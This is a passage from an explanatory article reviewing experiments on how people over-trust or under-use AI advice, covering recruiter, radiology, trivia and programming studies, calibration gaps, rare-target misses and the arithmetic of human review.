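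One task shows why a general check is not enough. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Thinking of that test takes knowledge and time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

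A check that takes little effort can also reassure people. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. These were short exercises with little at stake, as one participant pointed out, so programmers may well be more careful at work.

### Confident wording hides errors

A person who has time to check only some answers needs to know which ones are doubtful. Often the only clue is the wording, which can be unreliable. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a researcher argues that readers are primed to trust fluent text, so they mistake plausible-sounding answers for true ones.

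Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They worked out the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see. They showed 122 people the answers with the model's explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Different groups saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

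People's confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' internal confidence did, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% to 60% for people's confidence and 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the reader.

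The calibration gap may partly come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who correctly believed that chatbots usually do better would look overconfident in this experiment. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain the discrimination gap, which matters more here because people need to know which answers to check.

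In a second round of experiments with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". UC Irvine (2025) noted in announcing the results that chatbots don't state their confidence unprompted. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps.

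These are old models. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a later study in which four language models tended to overrate their own performance on tasks such as trivia questions, as did the human participants. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still treats the mismatch between models' confidence and reality as an open problem, especially for agents that must repeatedly decide whether to act, verify or ask for help. But its opening examples come from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems.

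Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tried to estimate how often confident wording leads people to accept a wrong answer. They first prompted GPT-4o and two smaller models to answer thousands of exam questions with a phrase showing how certain they were, and counted how many of the most confident answers were wrong. Separately, they showed bilingual people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They then multiplied the two rates:

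| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The product is calculated in the same way as *p* × *m*, but only for confident answers. Japanese had the highest figure even though GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese. The same people were more willing to rely on an answer in Japanese than in English, however it was worded, and so took hedges less seriously. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

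Multiplying the two rates gives only a rough estimate, because they come from different sets of questions. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer, so they couldn't notice mistakes in the answer itself. The researchers also used the same reliance rates for every model, so their figures can't show whether people trust a better model more, only how much less they would have to trust a weaker one for it to do less harm. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was wrong in 38% of its confident English answers. If people relied on two-thirds of GPT-4o's confident answers, they would have to rely on fewer than one in five of Llama's for Llama to do less harm.

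Friendliness may have a similar effect to confidence. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants saw answers that opened with a compliment on the question and included emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who saw a neutral chatbot's answers. The increase was nearly as large for right answers, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

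### Access to an answer replaces "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right could decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always leave a question unanswered. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

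In the first experiment, some participants could put the questions to the live model. The second replaced it with wrong answers that the model had given earlier, because the live version sometimes failed to respond. In the last three, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The fourth experiment added a reminder of these stakes to every question, and the fifth showed the AI's answer without waiting for anyone to ask. The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer:

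| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, accuracy rewarded | AI available, accuracy rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | | |
| Second | 44% | 3% | | |
| Third | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People said "I don't know" less often when they had the AI, and rewarding accuracy did little to reverse this. Rewards recovered about a fifth of the drop in the fourth and fifth experiments and almost none in the third. They had a larger effect on accuracy. Without rewards, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Rewards raised accuracy with the AI to between 14% and 17%, recovering roughly a third of the loss. People offered rewards asked the AI less often, and some of them evidently trusted their own memory instead.

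The averages in the fourth experiment imply that participants offered rewards lost about six cents per question with the AI, compared with about half a cent without it. Those with the AI could have lost nothing by declining every time. Yet people with access to the AI felt more confident. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, theirs averaged 76 out of 100 without rewards, compared with 30 for people working alone.

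Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The researchers also tried the questions on three leading chatbots, which often got them right, except for the hardest one. A person used to chatbots like those had some reason to accept the advice, and may have relied on it appropriately by Fok and Weld's standard, which judges reliance by what one could expect beforehand. The experiments are better evidence of how much people trust a chatbot they have never used. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

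### Attention drifts when errors are rare

People can also miss errors without deciding to check less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, the tendency to monitor a trusted automatic system poorly. They found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The father is more likely to trust the app when it gives no warning if he is also keeping a toddler away from the sweets.

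Attention fades even when people have only one thing to watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarizes research on vigilance, which has found that the longer people watch for infrequent and unpredictable signals, the worse they get at detecting them. Nobody seems able to keep up efficient attention for hours. High reliability adds to the problem, because operators whose system fails once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail.

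The signals in the older vigilance experiments vanished after a moment. A medical scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a chatbot's answer. Even then, people miss rare things more often than common ones. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for target objects. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

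When someone checks AI advice, the errors are the targets, and Weidinger's two systems have error rates of 50% and 1%, the same as the target rates in the image searches. If people checked advice the way they searched those images, they would miss four times as large a share of the better system's errors. But the better system would make only a fiftieth as many errors, so about a twelfth as many would go uncaught. The rare-target effect is therefore a good reason to expect people to check a better system less carefully, but on these figures the effect is far too small to make the better system more harmful.

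The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Only three or four in 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, so here too the miss rate changed by a much smaller factor than the cancer rate.

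The rise was steeper in a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They therefore missed the rarest items about nine times as often as the more common ones. The miss rate may have risen faster than the items' frequency fell, though the two groups may also have differed in how common their items were and how easy they were to see. Players adjusted to how often each kind of item turned up. A person checking AI advice might similarly stay alert to the errors a system often makes, such as bad arithmetic, and overlook an unusual one.

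When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and want stronger evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

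Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught their mistakes if they could correct their last response. Many had apparently seen the target and answered too fast. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later research has mostly found the effect hard to reduce. It also reports that drivers notice road hazards less when the hazards become rare.

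### Do visible failures keep people alert?

If people overlook errors because they rarely see any, showing them more errors might help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of getting people to find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This method also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

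Dissanayake and colleagues looked for something similar in their programming experiment. Besides the two tasks with a silent defect, each participant had two where the agent's code was correct and two where it visibly failed the automatic tests. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of the 11 that had one correct task in between. Several participants said that a failure had made them more suspicious, and the researchers suggest that the suspicion wore off after a single success.

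The samples are very small, with 24 cases from 12 people and 11 from six, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The tasks also varied in difficulty, as participants fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A more serious problem is that participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, their rate should have returned to around 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance may explain much of the low figure. The 50% rate right after a failure is only modestly higher than 39%, and overall participants did about as well before a visible failure as after one.

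Telling people about the errors they had missed may have helped more. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They didn't check more often, but they were better at recognizing a defect when a check revealed one. One participant who had been sure of all three solutions learned that one had failed and began to suspect traps in the questions. However, everyone got this feedback, so the improvement might be due to practice.

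Even if the most striking figures are right, they are a weak argument for a less reliable system. Suppose people catch 50% of silent errors straight after a visible failure and 9% otherwise. They would miss about 91% of the silent errors from a system that fails visibly in 1% of tasks, and about 70% from one that fails visibly in half of tasks. The second system would do less harm only if it made fewer than about 1.3 times as many silent errors as the first, and its users would have to put up with visible failures in half their tasks.

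## Have experiments found people doing worse with a better system?

Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people can make worse decisions with a more accurate system. To test this, researchers have to give similar groups of people systems of different accuracy. They can then compare the share of decisions that are right overall, or the share that are right when the advice is wrong. People with the better system can easily do worse on the second measure and still do better on the first, because they get wrong advice less often.

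### Recruiters with four kinds of help

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour at their usual rates, about $40 on average, and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability and rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' math skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

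He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost all of the time. The 85% AI was the best that any of roughly 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. The almost perfect AI passed on the true answers. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with their assigned help, learning each time whether they had decided correctly. The results below come from the other 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each figure for an AI group is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

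| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The 75% group made slightly more right decisions than the 85% group, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The evidence for a difference comes from a score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, ranging from 1 for wrong and extremely confident to 10 for right and extremely confident. The 75% group scored 0.21 points higher, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The 75% group may therefore have been better at judging how confident to be, without being much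 better at choosing candidates.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The number of times they clicked to open sections of the application did not differ reliably, so the 75% group apparently thought longer about much the same information.

Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI, though only the 75% group's advantage was statistically significant. The group without AI had the lowest average on both measures of accuracy, and the group with the almost perfect AI had by far the highest. If recruiters' accuracy dips as the AI improves, the dip is small and occurs between 75% and 85% AI accuracy. In a passage from *Co-Intelligence* that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, Ethan Mollick wrongly says that recruiters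 with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

### How many of the AI's errors did the recruiters catch?

Dell’Acqua does not report miss rates, but his averages allow a rough estimate. For yes-or-no decisions,

$$\text{uncaught errors} = \frac{\text{advice followed} - \text{right decisions} + \text{AI's error rate}}{2},$$

with every term as a share of all cases. This gives uncaught errors in about 1.4% of cases with the 75% AI and 7.3% with the 85% AI. In other words, recruiters missed about 5% of the poorer AI's errors and 48% of the better one's. The better AI therefore did more harm per use by the formula *p* × *m* × *L*, if each error was equally costly. But the 75% group also rejected right advice in about 23% of all cases, compared with 18% for the 85% group. That extra under-reliance canceled out most of what they gained by catching errors.

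The 5% figure is hard to believe. Recruiters working alone got 28% of applications wrong, so they would have had to do far better than usual on the applications the AI got wrong. The estimate is also sensitive to small inaccuracies. If the 75% AI was right on only 72% of the scored applications, the miss rate would double to 10%. The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, since people who overrule an AI almost half the time will usually catch more of its errors.

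The 85% group overruled their AI about a quarter of the time, so most of them were paying some attention. Collins points out that they would have done better by following it every time.

### How far can one trust the recruiter experiment?

Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, because the statistical evidence is borderline and the two AIs were fairly similar. He also notes that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words more than to the percentages. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it in more modest terms.

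Practice with the AI would have done little to correct a wrong impression of it. Over eight applications, the 75% accurate AI would make two errors on average, and the 85% accurate AI would make 1.2. Recruiters had about a 10% chance of seeing no errors from the 75% AI and a 27% chance of seeing none from the 85% AI.

Dell'Acqua reports that the effect came from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable recruiting experience, the 75% AI raised the ten-point score by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.06. Among the others, the gains were 0.12 and 0.07. But the less experienced group was small, and he did not test whether the difference between the groups could be chance. The less experienced recruiters did, however, make the right decision slightly more often with the 85% AI, though that could also be chance.

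Even if the pattern is real, experience had a drawback as well as a benefit. The almost perfect AI raised the share of right decisions by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters but by only 11 among experienced ones, who presumably overruled it more often. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

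The paper's summary also says that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. The results for the 32 scored applications don't show this. These recruiters' advantage over the group without AI was 0.30 points in both the first and the second half, so any learning beyond that group's must have happened during the practice round.

The experiment is widely cited, but it seems never to have appeared in a journal, and nobody appears to have published a replication. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, called the results "clear and striking" but still cited them as a 2022 working paper. The time difference is solid enough to suggest that people put in less effort with a better AI, but the loss of accuracy needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

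### Better on average, worse when the advice is wrong

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested a wider difference in accuracy on a much simpler task. They asked 36 students to decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Each student did this 400 times with an aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 times with one that was right 50% of the time, and 400 times alone. The students found out after every answer whether it was right, so they had many chances to learn how good each aid was.

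When the aid was wrong, students were less accurate with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to complacency, arguing that students neglected the shape itself because they relied on the aid. But the 82% aid was wrong much less often. Overall, students were about two percentage points more accurate with it on the difficult shapes and almost equally accurate with either aid on the easy ones.

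The researchers excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid misled them, taking this as a sign that they weren't trying. But students who relied heavily on the aid would also make these errors, so excluding them may have made complacency look milder than it was.

In a second experiment, another 36 students saw the same aids in random order, so the aid could change with each shape. The reliable aid again made students more accurate overall, but this time Zhang and colleagues do not report that students were worse at catching its errors. They suggest that students had trouble telling the aids apart and judged each suggestion by itself. If that is right, people need a fairly stable impression of a system's quality before they start checking its advice less carefully.

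An experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group shows that looking only at cases where the AI fails can be misleading. On a task that the researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong, 84% of consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI, according to Mollick's account in Big Think. On other tasks, AI made the consultants' work better and faster. The experiment compared GPT-4 with no AI, so it can't show whether a weaker model would have misled fewer people. Unlike the recruiter experiment, it has passed peer review, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (HBS AI Institute, 2026).

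*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) also found that people did better overall when the system was more reliable. The reliability of an automatic aid changed between blocks of trials, and participants got immediate feedback. Their trust did not follow the aid's reliability in the same way as their performance, which suggests that people can benefit from a better system without judging its quality accurately.

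### Does an unreliable system keep people awake?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency, which is sometimes taken as evidence that reliability itself makes people careless. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

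After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. The constant group in this main comparison included people with a poor system as well as people with a good one. This suggests that people become careless when a system's performance never surprises them. It doesn't support the idea that a company could keep its staff alert by buying a steadily mediocre system.

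When participants had nothing to do except watch the automatic system, they noticed its failures very well, whether or not its reliability changed. They did worse only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. People in hospitals and law offices also divide their attention between tasks, so the finding still matters there, but taking away other tasks might help more than changing the system.

Other human-factors experiments have varied how much of a job the automation does. With more automation, people generally perform better while it works, but worse if it breaks down and they have to take over. The trade-off is greatest when a system goes from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. For the father in the supermarket, that would mean switching from an app that lists the ingredients in large print to one that tells him what to buy. If the second app crashes,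 he may be less prepared to choose for himself.

These experiments support Bainbridge's worry about operators who have to take over from a machine. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because an automatic system can do the whole job and still do it badly. They also measure what happens after an obvious breakdown, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot looks much like a right one.

### Thirteen language models, from weak to strong

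Only a few experiments have compared people using language models of different quality. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested the largest differences in quality by randomly assigning professionals to one of 13 models or to none. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the first of two experiments, in which 300 translators completed 1,800 tasks. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. These results contradict the idea that people generally do worse with better systems, at least in translation.

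In the second experiment, from another paper called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included revising a financial report and analyzing the results of a test, and expert graders marked the work out of 7. On the tasks that needed no outside tools, access to a model raised the average grade from 3.5 to 4.3. But the model's strength made no difference to the grade, even though stronger models did much better work on their own. People with newer models did finish faster, taking about 8% less time for each year of progress.

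The flat grades are weak evidence of over-reliance. In the recruiter experiment, people put in less effort as the AI improved, which wiped out the gain. That explanation doesn't fit here, because the strongest models scored between 5 and 6 by themselves, so participants would have done better by simply handing in the model's answer. Merali concludes that they made good drafts worse. They may instead have written poorer prompts than the researchers and never seen answers of that quality. The grades also measure overall quality, which could stay the same while the number of serious uncaught errors went up or down.

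In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues attributed people's reluctance to follow the AI largely to overconfidence in their own information. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a person can evidently pay less attention to the evidence and still give the AI's advice too little weight.

How strongly people respond to accuracy also matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants who had watched a diagram generator fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time could then bid for the right to use it. They earned 50 cents if it drew the diagram they wanted. Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue and didn't mind risk would have bid about 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

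So a fivefold fall in the error rate raised bids by less than a third. If people used the generator in proportion to their bids, those who had seen the best version would meet about a quarter as many errors in total, despite using it more. The low bids may have been sensible, since success also depended on how well participants described the diagram. The experiment did not test whether participants would notice mistakes, but it gives no sign that people increase their use of a better system enough to cancel out its lower error rate.

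### Poor systems do harm too

In Dell'Acqua's model, a useless system does no harm because people ignore it and check everything themselves. Experiments suggest that real people find this difficult. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of research on automatic diagnostic aids found that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below a certain threshold. Zhang and colleagues put this threshold at 70% to 75%.

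People could avoid the loss by ignoring the aid, but many don't. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but may still depend on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better alone. Someone with several things to do may accept a poor aid because it frees attention for other tasks. Even people who distrust the aid may spend time considering its suggestions. In the first of Zhang and colleagues' two experiments, students answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid. The aid did not make them significantly more accurate in either experiment.

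The threshold is best read as a rough average. It should depend on how well people do the task alone, since an aid that is right 70% of the time is more useful to someone who is right 55% of the time than to someone who is right 95% of the time. It probably also depends on how obvious the errors are. An app that labels a bottle of water as a nut product is easier to overrule than one that misses almond flour.

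The "bad" AI in the recruiter experiment was right 75% of the time, which is at or above the threshold and slightly better than the recruiters' own 72%. The experiment therefore compared a fairly useful system with a somewhat better one, and did not test how recruiters would have coped with a really poor one. Weidinger's 50% system is far below the threshold. For it to do less harm per use than the 99% system, users would have to catch nearly all of its errors, and people who keep depending on such a poor aid are unlikely to do that.

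## When is it right to defer to the system?

People can also do harm by checking a system's advice. If the system makes fewer mistakes than its user, a user who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a warning about over-reliance makes that more likely. A doctor might dismiss a tumor that the software flagged, or a bank clerk might release a fraudulent payment. This is the most serious objection to the worry about the 99% system, because it gets stronger as systems improve.

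### Reviewing a system that is rarely wrong

Suppose a system decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and leaves every right answer alone cuts the error rate to 0.2%. The table shows what happens if the reviewer shares most of the system's blind spots, or sometimes overturns right answers:

| Reviewer | System's errors caught | Right answers overturned | Wrong final decisions |
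|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 (1%) |
| Catches 80% of errors | 80 | 0 | 20 (0.2%) |
| Catches 10% of errors | 10 | 0 | 90 (0.9%) |
| Catches 80%, overturns 1% of right answers | 80 | 99 | 119 (1.2%) |
| Catches 10%, overturns 1% of right answers | 10 | 99 | 189 (1.9%) |

A reviewer who judges 80% of ordinary cases correctly may catch far fewer than 80% of the system's errors, because a blurred scan or a badly drafted contract is hard for both of them. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the system's, both are wrong in 0.2% of cases. If the reviewer also misjudges every case the system gets wrong, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the review catches none of the system's errors.

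Overturning right answers matters so much because the system gives 99 of them for every wrong one. In 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 errors breaks even by overturning about one right answer in 124. A reviewer who catches as many but overturns 1% of right answers would raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 119. With a system that is right only 80% of the time, the same reviewer would cut wrong decisions from 2,000 to 480. So a reviewer who helps with one version of a system can do harm with a more accurate one.

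Suppose a reviewer forms an independent opinion that is right 80% of the time. She will disagree with the 99% system in 20.6% of cases. The system is right and she is wrong in 19.8% of cases (0.99 × 0.2), and she is right and the system is wrong in 0.8% (0.01 × 0.8). When they disagree, the system is therefore right 96% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should overrule it only when her own evidence is more than 99% reliable. A second opinion is rarely that reliable, but looking something up can be. If the father reads "almond flour" on the label, he can overrule even an excellent app, but a feeling that the biscuits look nutty isn't enough to show that the app is wrong.

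Imperfect systems are more useful when the job is to spot dangers and a false alarm does little harm, because a warning from either the person or the system is then enough to act on. Radpour (2026) argues this for laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, together they miss only 6%, provided that their errors are independent. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, they miss 15%. These figures also assume that the researcher acts on every warning. If their errors were not independent, the researcher and AI in the first example could together miss anything from none to 20% of hazards. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, and gives uncritical acceptance of wrong AI advice as an example.

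### Do people and AI fail on the same cases?

In the one large test that covers many kinds of task, people and the AI model tended to get the same questions wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared 420 online workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long stories, facts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was right 68.9% of the time. Several people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 49.9% of the time. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on about half of the questions that the model got wrong. They were right on fewer than three in ten of those questions, which is 8.9% of all questions.

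Giving those questions to people would have raised accuracy to almost 78%, but only if someone could identify them in advance. The researchers tried to do this by comparing the model's confidence with people's. The best method reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

They also selected the questions on which the model was least confident and showed another group its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On these questions, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. People who saw the suggestions were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model alone. This group adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

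The 61% overstates the damage from over-reliance. People who adopted a suggestion in those cases were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. On the questions the model got wrong, people were right 24.6% of the time with suggestions and 19.3% without, a difference that could be chance. This means many people who accepted a wrong answer would have given a wrong answer anyway. The suggestions clearly helped only where the model was right, and people were still poor at noticing its errors. Experts might do better, especially on the science questions.

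### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and both together. Differences were measured in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

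The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on every task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

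*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests the loss persists. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI and will add new ones automatically. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20.

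AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The finding that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task is also tentative, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The experiments may also make people look worse than they would be with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by about 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of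 the two by about 0.3. None of the experiments had varied feedback directly, so something else may explain the difference. Many real jobs also offer little feedback; a recruiter, for example, never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done.

### Why people reject good advice

One reason is **algorithm aversion**, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. People often forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a human's. The father might delete his app after it beeps at a nutmeg cake, yet keep asking a friend who has made worse mistakes. People may also fear taking all the blame if they follow software that turns out to be wrong. But some experiments find that people prefer a machine's advice, a preference psychologists call algorithm appreciation.

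Professionals underuse good advice too. Wharton's account of Moehring's research describes an experiment with hundreds of radiologists. Those with an AI tool did about as well as those without one, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Those who had the tool considered its predictions but gave them too little weight.

People can reject an AI's advice because they are overconfident in their own judgment, even if they don't distrust the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting their fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to weigh the AI's evidence properly would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found that radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but underrated the AI. Showing the radiologists how accurate the AI is might therefore help them, while the fact-checkers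 would learn more from seeing how often they themselves were wrong.

Agreement can also mislead people. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in teams, answered a question, saw the answers of two AI teammates and could then change their own. By the researchers' count, teams failed to take correct AI advice (under-reliance) in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by wrong advice in 1.7%. They still did better than either people or AI alone. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the players took the shared mistake for confirmation, and the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

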